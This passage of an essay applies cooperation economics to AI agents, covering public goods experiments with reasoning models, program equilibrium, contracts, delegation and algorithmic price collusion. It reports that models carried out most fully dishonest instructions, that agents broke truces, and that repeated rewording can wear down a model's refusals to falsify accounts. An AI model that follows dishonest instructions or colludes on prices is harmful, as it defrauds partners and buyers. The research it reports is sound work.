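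A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Cooperation also changed greatly between generations. Among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57%. All these models now have successors, which may behave differently again. A firm that upgrades its agent mid-contract could unintentionally change how the agent treats a partner.

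Smaller models seem not to do backward induction. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) cooperated more when the game had no fixed end. But it seemed only to associate a fixed end with less cooperation, and did not reason back round by round. Models smaller than that did not adjust their play to whether the game had a fixed end.

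### Reasoning models that keep their money

Some developers train models to reason at length before they answer. If calculating further undermines cooperation, these models should cooperate less than models that answer at once, and several experiments have found that they do.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a four-player public goods game and doubled whatever the players put into the shared pot. A player who put in a point got half a point back, and the other three got half a point each. In 100 single games, OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96 times and its reasoning model o1 contributed 20 times. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed every time, and its reasoning version contributed twice.

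The models in these comparisons may differ in other ways, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o itself work through a series of steps before it chose. With 15 steps, its contributions fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also reduced them by more than half.

In a single game, a selfish player should keep the money, so o1's choices there show selfishness, not a lack of foresight. The repeated version is more revealing. Groups of four played ten rounds, knowing only that future interactions were uncertain. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. But GPT-4o then contributed less and less, and groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

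The o1 players could have earned about five times as much by contributing, so they hadn't calculated far enough ahead to serve their own interests. They seem to have compared the contribution only with its immediate return, which was smaller.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a game. In each round, every player received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a shared pool, and joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without these sanctions. The researchers multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared the total equally among its members. Members of the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens, each of which could give another member one token or take three away. If everyone in that group contributed everything and nobody used the sanctions, each player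 would earn 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

| Player | Average contribution, out of 20 | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
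| o3-mini, high reasoning effort (one run) | 12.6 | 37.0 |

The reasoning models, in the last five rows, contributed less than the others. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that it would contribute nothing because nobody in its group could punish it. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned longer, the opposite of what Li and Shirado found with GPT-4o. The evidence for the o3-mini result is weak, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could do only one run at the highest reasoning setting. The players in that run earned less than if nobody had contributed, probably because they punished each other more than the other models did.

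So reasoning often reduced cooperation in the models of 2024 and early 2025, much as written reasoning did in the long games of *The Memory Curse*. But it doesn't have to, since the Claude models in Affonso's later test cooperated far more than GPT-5 Nano, and which company trained a model mattered more than how well it reasoned. No one seems to have repeated the public goods experiments with the leading models of late 2026.

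### Thinking further than your partner

Thinking further ahead is useful only if the partner does too. Economists study this with a guessing game called the beauty contest. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If you think the others will pick at random, you should expect an average of 50 and pick 33. If you think they will reason the same way and pick 33, you should pick 22, and so on down to 0.

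Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models play 16 versions of this game that other researchers had run with people. The models usually picked lower numbers than people had, which suggests that they reasoned through more steps. In one version, students had averaged 36.7, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.8 and GPT-4o mini 22.2 when told that their opponents were students.

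But against those students, the winning number would have been about 24.5, so the model that reasoned less would have come closer. A firm makes the same mistake if it defects in the first month against a partner that would have cooperated until betrayed, earning 14 over ten months when it could have earned 32. An agent that predicts its partner well will therefore often cooperate for longer than one that only reasons through to the logical conclusion.

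The models also missed a simpler argument for choosing 0 when there are only two players. The average lies halfway between their numbers, so two-thirds of it is always nearer the lower one, and 0 can't lose whatever the other player picks. In an earlier experiment, 10% of students and 37% of the audience at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0. The models could follow a long chain of guesses about other players, but none of their answers explained why 0 is always safe.

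Models do not reason more deeply than people in every study. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports that its agents took at most about one step of reasoning, fewer than people do. The studies used different models and instructions, so neither result describes AI agents in general.

People's expectations about how AI agents reason also matter, because of the doubt that Kreps and colleagues described. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people who played the guessing game for money chose lower numbers when they believed they were playing against language models. If people assume an agent will calculate to the end, they may defect earlier, even if the agent would have cooperated. But the people in the study also expected the models to be cooperative, which could have the opposite effect.

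### Foresight when there is no last round

Backward induction needs a last round to start from. Most trading relationships have no fixed end, and in those foresight helps cooperation.

Suppose a partnership between two firms has a 75% chance of continuing after each month, and one firm will punish any betrayal permanently. If the other firm cheats, it gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later month. If it looks only one month ahead, it expects to lose 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so it cheats. If it looks two months ahead, it expects to lose about 2.6, so it stays honest. In this example, cooperation fails when the firm doesn't look far enough ahead. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that agents that reason can avoid such failures without special training.

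Language models cooperate when they don't know which round is the last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), they cooperated in 89 to 95% of choices throughout a 15-round prisoner's dilemma whose length the researchers hid from them.

The best recent evidence on people comes from an experiment in *Rationality and Cooperation* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos, 2026) that compared more and less rational players. First, 256 people made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. People whose choices were consistent with one another counted as more rational. The researchers then divided them into four groups by this score, without telling them, and had them play 30 repeated prisoner's dilemmas within their group, each with a 75% chance of continuing after every round.

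All the groups cooperated about equally often in the very first round. By the last games, the most rational quarter cooperated nearly 80% of the time and everyone else about 50%. The researchers estimated each person's strategy and how often they failed to follow it. In the second half, the most rational quarter made the wrong move 2.4% of the time and the others 8.5%. Each mistake can disrupt cooperation for several rounds, as when the late van set off a cycle of punishment.

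In earlier experiments, only groups of highly intelligent people learned to cooperate in open-ended games. Intelligence seems to help in a different way, by making people better at tracking what their strategy requires after each round. *Facing the Grim Truth*, in which people played against robots, also links cognitive ability to fewer strategic errors.

This is good evidence that being more consistent can help people cooperate, but the game made cooperation unusually easy. Mutual cooperation paid 48, betraying a cooperator paid 50 and mutual defection paid 25. By the formula for permanent punishment, a discount factor of (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08 would have been enough to sustain cooperation, compared with 0.5 for the payoffs in the earlier table. Where betrayal pays better, consistent people might betray each other more consistently. The experiment also measured consistency, not how far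 ahead people looked.

AI agents don't clearly have this advantage yet. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, even the most consistent model departed from the closest simple strategy in 7% of rounds. That is a different measure, but it gives little reason to think those models were more consistent than the people Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues tested.

Better forecasts could also turn an open-ended relationship into one with a known end. If the supplier's agent works out from falling orders that the manufacturer will drop the product in March, it has less reason to deliver as agreed in February, because there is less future trade to lose. The manufacturer's agent may expect this and pay late in January.

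The firms can prevent the unravelling if a neutral third party can tell which of them broke the agreement first. Suppose each firm leaves a deposit of 2.5 with the third party and forfeits it if it is the first to defect, or if both defect at once. A firm that betrays the other in the last month then loses more than the 2 it gains, so both cooperate in that month. Because the unravelling would have started there, they have no reason to defect earlier either. One deposit from each firm is therefore enough to protect cooperation in all ten months, however far ahead the two agents can calculate.

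### Agreements that need an uncertain future

Some agreements work because nobody can predict how they will be affected. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people can agree on constitutional rules more easily than on particular decisions. A rule lasts for years and covers many cases, so people don't know whether it will mostly help or hurt them, and they have a reason to choose one that works well for everyone.

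Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier consider a rule that whoever causes a delay pays the other $1,000 without disputing it. The rule saves each firm $200 in legal costs per delay. They expect ten delays, and each thinks it will cause about five. The payments should then cancel out and each firm should save $2,000, so both accept.

Now suppose an AI agent predicts that the supplier will cause eight of the ten. The supplier would pay $8,000, receive $2,000 and save $2,000 in legal costs, so it would lose $4,000 and refuse. But the manufacturer would gain $8,000, so it could offer the supplier $5,000 to accept the rule and both would still be better off. The forecast changes who pays whom, as in Coase's example of the rancher, and the firms lose the benefit of the rule only if they can't agree on the payment. Two firms can probably agree, but millions of citizens choosing a constitution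 would find it much harder, even with agents to bargain for them.

Insurance is more fragile because information can make everyone worse off if it arrives before people have insured themselves, as Jack Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). Suppose one of 100 households will lose $10,000 this year and nobody knows which. Each pays $100 into a pool that covers the loss. If each would pay up to $150 for that protection, the pool makes every household $50 better off.

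Then a forecast identifies the unlucky household. The other 99 leave, the pool dissolves and that household bears the whole $10,000. The forecast has destroyed protection that was worth $5,000 more to the households than it cost them, without preventing any damage. A side payment can't bring the pool back, because the 99 no longer face a risk and gain nothing from sharing one.

A less precise forecast does some of the same harm. If it narrows the danger to ten households, the other ninety leave, and the remaining ten must each pay $1,000 for cover that used to cost $100.

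Each household still has a reason to buy a private forecast. If the forecast costs $20, it has a 99% chance of saving the household its $100 payment. But if every household buys one, they spend $2,000 in total and the pool fails, leaving them all uninsured. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and AI agents that make forecasts cheaper will make the temptation to buy one harder to resist.

Forecasts are useful when people can act on them. If the threatened household could prevent the damage with a $2,000 repair, the group would save $8,000. A pool that the households had already joined could pay for the repair for $20 each. So it helps to agree on the insurance before making the forecast, with a contract that keeps everyone in the pool until the year ends.

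That is difficult if people can already foresee their risks when they sign. A law could forbid insurers to use forecasts, but households could still consult their own agents, and those who learned they were safe would stay out. The government could make membership compulsory, as some countries do with health insurance. The pool would then survive whatever the forecasts showed, but 99 households would be paying for a risk they know they don't have.

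## Emotional commitment: can code replace guilt, anger and loyalty?

A deposit stops a firm from cheating because the firm would lose the money if it did. Feelings can also stop people from cheating. Someone who would be miserable after cheating a friend can make a believable promise without leaving a deposit.

The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank developed this idea in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) and the book *Passions Within Reason* (1988), respectively. Both built on Thomas Schelling's work on commitment, which means making a promise or threat believable by removing or penalising the option to go back on it. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) gives the example of a general who burns the bridges behind the army so that the enemy knows the army can't retreat. Guilt and anger can work the same way because people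 can't decide not to feel them.

### A promise and a threat

Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells two of Frank's examples, one about partners in a restaurant and one about a farmer whose neighbour lets cattle into the wheat.

Suppose a cook and a manager each earn $40,000 a year and could earn $60,000 each by opening a restaurant together. The manager would keep the accounts and could take $30,000 of the cook's share without the cook finding out. A manager who only calculates would take it and make $90,000, leaving the cook with $30,000. The cook foresees this and refuses, so both stay at $40,000.

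Now suppose stealing would make the manager feel so guilty that they would pay $35,000 to be rid of the feeling. Theft is then worth only $55,000 to them, less than the $60,000 from honesty. If the cook knows this, the restaurant opens. The manager earns $20,000 a year more than they would if they were incapable of guilt, and they never feel guilty because they don't steal.

In the other example, suppose the neighbour saves $500 a year by letting the cattle graze on the farmer's wheat, which does $1,000 of damage. The farmer could recover the $1,000 in court, but suing would cost $2,000. A calm farmer wouldn't sue, and the neighbour knows it. A farmer who gets angry enough to accept a $1,000 loss would sue, and the neighbour would end up $500 worse off. So the neighbour keeps the cattle at home, and the angry farmer never has to pay for a lawsuit.

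An AI agent could easily replace the farmer's anger. If it cut the cost of suing to $300, even a calm farmer would sue over $1,000 of damage. The manager's guilt is harder to replace, because cheaper lawsuits don't help a cook who never discovers the theft.

This depends on whether other people can recognise the feeling. The cook gets $60,000 with an honest manager and $30,000 with a thief, so the restaurant is better than the old job if the chance that the manager is honest is more than one in three. Suppose only 20% of managers are honest, but 80% of the honest ones and 20% of the thieves have an open manner when they make a promise. Half of the managers with that manner are honest, so the cook should accept an offer from one of them. If thieves learn to copy the manner perfectly, the chance falls back to 20% and the cook should refuse everyone.

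In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) uses the blush as an example of a sign that people can't easily control. A blush is embarrassing when it gives away a lie, but people can trust someone who is known to blush.

Experiments partly support the theory. Reed and DeScioli describe one in which people talked before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, but their partners didn't clearly respond to the smiles. In another experiment, one player proposed how to split a dollar, and the other could accept the offer or destroy the whole dollar. Before making the offer, the proposer saw a written demand and a short video of an actress who looked either angry or neutral. The angry face raised offers when the demand was for 70% of the money. It made no difference when the demand was for half, which proposers already found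 believable.

So anger made the threat more credible, but it also helped the actress get more than an equal share. A commitment benefits the person who can make it, and sometimes only that person. If two angry people each insist on 70%, neither gets anything.

### Why asking about the price loses trust

People also care how someone reaches a decision. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) points out that we are impressed by a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper and wary of one who first asks how long it is. The paper's model explains why a person can benefit from not asking.

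Suppose the supplier earns 3 a month from honest trade with the manufacturer, and the trade has a 75% chance of continuing after each month. The relationship is then worth 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12 to the supplier. Each month it could instead sell the manufacturer's parts to someone else, which would earn it 5 in nine months out of ten and 25 in the tenth. The manufacturer gains 3 from each delivery and loses 40 if the parts don't come.

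A supplier that checks the outside offer every month will turn down 5 but accept 25, since 25 is more than the 12 it would give up. Working with such a supplier would give the manufacturer an average payoff of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 40 = −1.3 a month, so the manufacturer should avoid it.

If the manufacturer left only after a betrayal, a supplier that checked every month could expect to earn 16 in total, so it would check. If the manufacturer instead leaves as soon as it sees the supplier checking, a supplier that checks will lose the relationship anyway and might as well sell elsewhere, which earns it 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7 on average. The supplier does better by not checking, which earns it 12.

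In general, a supplier that doesn't look at how much it could gain by cheating stays honest if the relationship is worth more than the average temptation, while one that looks stays honest only if it is worth more than the largest. Hoffman and colleagues think this explains why close friends don't keep count of favours, and why voters distrust politicians who consult pollsters before taking a position.

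Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea in two experiments. In one, people could check the exact cost of helping someone before deciding whether to help. In the other, the researchers measured how long people thought about the cost. People calculated less when others could see how they decided. Observers correctly judged that those who helped without calculating were more trustworthy.

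In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the first experiment and extended it to people who punish wrongdoers. They again found that people who helped without checking the cost were more trustworthy, although the evidence that observers trusted them more was mixed. They did not find the same pattern for people who punished without checking the cost. The evidence therefore supports the argument about promises better than the argument about threats.

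A firm's AI agent can easily monitor every outside offer, which makes the firm like the supplier that always checks. By this argument, the firm's partners should trust it less, even if it has never let anyone down.

### Generosity as the cheaper mistake

*Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) offers a rival explanation of why people help strangers, one that doesn't require generosity to signal anything. Nobody can be sure that they will never meet a stranger again. Wrongly expecting another meeting wastes one favour, which is a smaller loss than the whole series of exchanges that someone misses by wrongly ruling it out.

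Suppose a favour costs 1 to do and is worth 3 to receive, and a stranger will cooperate until the other person defects. If the two meet only once, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3. If they meet ten times, cooperating earns 20, while defecting still earns only 3 because the stranger then stops. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when the chance of ten meetings rather than one is above 1/18, or about 5.6%.

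In their main example, Delton and colleagues used these costs and benefits to simulate 500 players over 10,000 generations. Half of all encounters were single and half were repeated, and players had only an unreliable clue about which kind they were in. When players concluded that an encounter was single, they were wrong 16% of the time. They still evolved to cooperate in 87% of the encounters they concluded were single if repeated ones lasted five rounds on average, and in 96% if repeated ones lasted ten. When better clues reduced the error rate to 7%, cooperation in the ten-round case fell to 47%.

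The signalling explanation and Delton's can both be true, but signalling better explains why people in Jordan's experiments calculated less when others could watch them decide.

The two explanations of generosity also predict different problems with AI agents. If generosity is a way of coping with uncertainty, an agent that predicts well could stop being generous to people its owner is very unlikely to meet again. A shop's agent might work out that a customer is a tourist flying home the next day and refuse a refund that a human assistant would have given. Tourists' treatment would then depend on a cognitive limit, the human assistant's inability to tell who will come back. If generosity is a signal, the shop has a reason to stop its agent from looking up where customers live, as long as customers can tell that the agent doesn't look.

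### Guilt at one remove

Guilt restrains people less if they can get someone else to cheat for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a task in which people reported die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it.

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they had to give the machine explicit rules for what to report. Others only set a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, and left the machine to work out how to reach it. Of these, 12 to 16% asked for honest reports. People were evidently much more willing to cheat when they didn't have to tell the machine explicitly to lie.

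In further experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or another person. They didn't always request more cheating from models than from people. But the models carried out most of the fully dishonest instructions, while the human agents carried out fewer than half. Adding warnings about the specific task could reduce the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

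A dishonest employer therefore faces one less obstacle when a model replaces an employee who might have refused. If restaurant managers behaved like the people who set goals, at most 16% would be honest, well below the one in three the cook needs. But cheating on a die roll doesn't harm a particular partner, so managers might behave better towards a cook they know.

People delegate selfish decisions to other people as well as to machines. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people who had to share money chose human agents who gave away the least. Its title reports that delegating to artificial agents instead makes behavior more prosocial, in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Instructing an agent in advance may help in such a game because nobody can back out halfway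 through.

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people who could secretly let a language model decide for them did so in 41% of cases on average. Payoffs were no lower than when everyone knew they were dealing with a person, so delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. The danger seems greatest when an agent's owner profits from a lie and can ask the agent for the profit without telling it to lie.

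### What an apology from a model is worth

If the manager's agent apologises for a missing payment, the cook learns very little. A language model can write a moving apology whether the money went missing by accident or because the manager told the model to take it. In the earlier example, the open manner was useful because honest managers had it four times as often as thieves. If honest and dishonest agents apologise equally often, an apology doesn't change the odds that the agent is honest.

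Anger has the same problem. The actress's angry face suggested that she might really destroy the dollar. An agent may write an angry message only because somebody wanted one, or because the model learned to write them in such situations. It may still carry out its threat, but its tone isn't much evidence that it will.

People lie in words too. In an experiment reported in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2014), people first chose between a generous and a mean split of some money, and later wanted others to trust them. A generous choice was most persuasive if the person had made it without knowing it would matter later, and if the others got a reliable report of it. When people who had chosen the mean split could describe their own choice, they lied about it and then betrayed those who trusted them.

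The equivalent for an AI agent is a record of what it did when it had no reason to impress anyone. A business could look at how often a model kept its promises in thousands of earlier deals and ignore how sincere they sound. Agents running rival vending machines, for example, have agreed to truces and then broken them. But a model's record is less informative if each owner gives it different instructions, because small changes in wording can greatly change how much it cooperates.

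People may take an agent's apologies seriously anyway. *Predictable and predictive emotions* notes that cheap talk and emotions often help strangers trust each other in one-off experiments. Someone who has learned to forgive people who sound sorry could easily forgive an agent too often.

### Programs that read each other

The best reply to these worries is that agents don't need feelings, because they may be able to commit themselves better than people can. Programs can show each other their code, which people can't do with their intentions. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz explored what this makes possible in *Program equilibrium* (2004).

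Suppose the supplier and the manufacturer will deal with each other once, with the usual payoffs. Each submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses. Both submit this one:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The two programs' texts match, so the firms cooperate and each earn 3. If the supplier submits any other program, the manufacturer's program defects, and the supplier earns at most 1. Neither firm can gain by switching programs, so both cooperate in a game where two sensible firms would normally defect. Their cooperation doesn't depend on future dealings or guilt.

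This program defects even against an equally cooperative program that has one extra comma. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more tolerant version. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. If two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. The program at each level above copies that move, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects against this version earns only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average.

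Programs can commit to threats in the same way. The supplier could submit a program that rejects any deal giving it less than 70% of the profit, and a manufacturer that read this program first would have to accept. If both firms submitted such programs at the same time, they would lose the deal, like the two angry people. Two petrol stations could also each submit a program that keeps prices high only if the other's does.

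### What worked among language models

*CoopEval* tested other ways to give self-interested players a reason to cooperate. Six language models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, under instructions to maximise their own points. With no mechanism to support cooperation, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. The researchers then added one of four such mechanisms.

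Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners but could see recent records. The other two mechanisms let players bind themselves. One is a mediator, a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a rule that everyone can read. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. This resembles Tennenholtz's program, except that a third party runs it.

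A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose it requires anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay them 3. With the payoffs in the earlier table, the defector then earns 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and the cooperator still gets 3. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does.

The models had to write the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which proposal to use. In the scores below, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

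| Mechanism | Average score | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with records of partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. Without a mechanism, this process drove out GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it drove out models that cooperated badly.

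This is good evidence that selfish agents can cooperate when the rules make it worthwhile. In theory all four mechanisms can support full cooperation, so the large differences between them come from how well the models used them. Tewolde, one of the lead researchers on *CoopEval*, suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts did best because they state plainly how the incentives change, whereas agents in a reputation system have to work out what a record means. Tewolde also warns that other versions of the same mechanisms could rank differently.

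The contracts benefited some models more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it could have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. The researchers remark that Claude was sometimes overly nice, which would have cost its owner money in a real market.

The experiment also assumed that contracts are enforced automatically and that mediators always follow their published rules. Real courts are slow, and a contract can penalise only what someone can prove, so the cook still couldn't collect a penalty for a theft that nobody noticed.

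Where the parties can observe a breach, however, a contract can work better than loyalty. Suppose the supplier that had to avoid looking at outside offers instead signs a contract to pay the manufacturer 60 if it sells the parts elsewhere. Its agent can now watch the market, because an offer of 25 no longer tempts it. If someone offers 100, the supplier can accept, pay the 60 and keep 40, which is more than the 12 the relationship was worth to it. The manufacturer loses 40 on the missing parts but receives 60, so it gains 20 instead of the 12 it expected from the relationship. Both earn more than they would have if the supplier had been blindly loyal and missed the offer.

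*CoopEval* did not test programs that read each other's code, but Tewolde describes a related experiment in which agents were told how similar they were to their partners. Agents generally cooperated more when the similarity score was higher, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful test or was arbitrary. They also tended to overestimate how similar they were to other models. A cheat could exploit such an agent just by claiming to be similar to it, but this would not work against Tennenholtz's program.

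### Knowing which program is running

Tennenholtz's program works because both players can see the real code. In practice, a company would have to show that the code it publishes is the code that makes its decisions. Someone who deals with a company's agent over the internet normally sees only the agent's answers.

Some computer chips can produce a signed statement identifying the file they are running. The statement includes a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if a single character does, so two firms could confirm that they use identical models without revealing them. People often resent being asked for such proof, but asking for it won't make software work less hard.

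Even identical models may behave differently, because each also follows its owner's instructions. The manufacturer won't publish its instructions, since they include how much it is willing to pay, and the supplier can't rule out that they also include an instruction to cheat. Publishing everything would do little to resolve this, because a model, unlike Tennenholtz's two-line program, consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably predict what it will do by reading them.

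A more practical approach is to leave the model unverified and put the promise in a small program that controls the money. The manufacturer could place its payment in an account that releases it when the carrier confirms delivery. Both firms can read and check the rule, and the payment doesn't depend on either agent's intentions. But this only works for promises that a simple rule can express. A supplier's promise to make an effort in an emergency is hard to write as a rule, and that is where people rely most on loyalty.

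A reliable agent also doesn't stop its owner from cheating. Even if the manager's bookkeeping agent provably can't falsify the accounts, the manager can still take cash from the till before the agent counts it, whereas guilt would have stopped the manager from doing either.

Code can also be too rigid. If a flood closes the road, a person who feels bound by a promise can explain the delay, and most partners will accept it. The account will hold back the payment unless the rule makes an exception for floods. The firms could let a human arbitrator overrule the program, but then each has to trust the arbitrator.

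### Can training give an agent a character?

Developers could instead train a model to be honest and make that hard to undo. Users who can reach a model only through its developer can't alter its training, much as people can't switch off their own conscience. All copies share the same training, so how one copy behaves is some evidence of how the others will.

Liu and colleagues' retraining experiment showed that training can make a model more cooperative. But a partner can exploit a model that always cooperates, so a useful character must also include a readiness to retaliate or leave.

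A model's character may also be less stable than a person's. Cooperation rates can change greatly between generations of a developer's models, so a partner who has learned to trust one version could be wrong to trust the next. An owner with the model's files can also retrain it and keep the old name.

Owners can also repeat a request after a model refuses it. Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests to falsify the accounts, and the manager asks five times, with new wording and a new conversation each time. If the refusals are independent, the manager has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of succeeding at least once. Even a model that refuses 99% of the time would have a 63% chance of giving in at least once in a hundred attempts. A human bookkeeper would remember the first request and might warn the cook. A model that forgets each conversation is as trustworthy as that bookkeeper only if it refuses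 almost without exception or someone keeps a record of the attempts.

Whether honest agents would survive in the market depends on whether partners can recognise them, and Frank's argument applies only when they can. The simulation that eliminated GPT-4o doesn't show that honest agents would fail, because players in its one-off games chose at the same time, so a cooperative model could not show beforehand that it would cooperate.

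If the cook could confirm which model kept the restaurant's accounts, and knew that it almost never falsified them, the manager would be willing to pay for that model because it would allow a partnership worth an extra $20,000 a year. If the cook couldn't confirm which model was used, the manager would earn most by advertising the honest model and using another one.

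## Pricing algorithms: when human limits protect buyers

Like the cook and the manager, two petrol station owners who keep their prices high each have to believe that the other won't cheat. But the owners cooperate at drivers' expense, so human limits protect buyers by making that cooperation fail.

### Why cartels among people are fragile

A cartel is a group of sellers that agree to keep prices up. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argued that the main problem for cartels is secret discounts. Each member earns the most by secretly offering a lower price to some of the others' customers while the others keep charging the high price. The others seldom see the discount, so they have to infer it from lost sales, which can also have an innocent cause. Stigler thought public tenders were ideal for cartels because officials open the bids in front of everyone, so each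 member learns at once who broke the agreement.

Cheating is harder to detect in a larger cartel. Suppose 1,000 customers are divided equally among the members, and one member cheats and wins 100 customers from the others. In a cartel of two, the other member loses 100 of its 500 customers and will surely notice. In a cartel of ten, each of the other nine loses about 11 of its 100 customers, which it could easily mistake for an ordinary bad month.

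Members also have to trust one another. Suppose each of the other members has a 95% chance of keeping to the high price, independently of the rest. The chance that they all do is 95% in a cartel of two, 86% in a cartel of four and 63% in a cartel of ten. A single member that undercuts the others can take their customers, so a nervous member of a large cartel may cut its price first. Any member or employee can also confess. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority offers up to £250,000 for information about a cartel, according to its *AI and collusion* (2026).

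In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler tested how the number of sellers affects collusion in laboratory markets. Sellers often colluded when there were two of them, but rarely when there were four.

### How large a cartel could get

A simple formula shows how much the speed of detection could matter. Suppose N sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and let V be the value today of the profit they would jointly earn by charging the high price forever. If they all keep to that price, each seller's share is worth V/N. A seller that charges slightly less gets nearly every customer, and so nearly all of the profit, until the others notice k years later. After that, every seller charges what the product costs and makes no profit.

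If d is the discount factor for one year, a stream of profit that starts in k years is worth dᵏ times as much as one that starts today. The cheat therefore gets V but loses the part that starts in k years, which leaves (1 − dᵏ)V. Keeping to the price is the better choice when

V/N ≥ (1 − dᵏ)V, or N ≤ 1/(1 − dᵏ).

| Time until the others notice | Largest possible cartel if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Two years | 5 |
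| One year | 10 |
| One month | 114 |
| One day | about 3,460 |

If speed were all that mattered, AI agents that watch rivals' prices could sustain a cartel in almost any market.

But the formula only tests whether sellers would keep to a price once they have settled on it. Many prices between cost and the monopoly price (the one that maximises the sellers' joint profit) could last, and sellers with different costs prefer different ones. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory of repeated games shows which outcomes sellers can sustain but doesn't predict which one they will reach. People usually have to talk to agree on a price, which is illegal and leaves evidence.

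The formula also assumes that no new seller enters, that even a small seller could serve the whole market, that members trust one another to keep to the high price, and that they can tell a rival's discount from bad luck. When signals are noisy, quick reactions can destroy cooperation, as with the two firms that watched their orders every day.

These omissions probably matter more than slow detection. Sellers in a laboratory see the results after every round, and the formula allows up to ten sellers to collude even with a one-year delay, so something else must stop groups of four from colluding. For the same reason, regulators couldn't achieve much by slowing detection. With d at 0.9, the delay would have to exceed 2.7 years before four sellers had a reason to cheat. AI agents are therefore most dangerous to buyers if they help sellers to settle on a high price without talking and to trust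 each other to keep it.

### Algorithms that learn from nothing

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple algorithms can do this. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table with an estimate of how much each possible price will earn in each situation, counting future profits. A situation here is a set of recent prices. After every period the program updates the estimate for the price it just charged:

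new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

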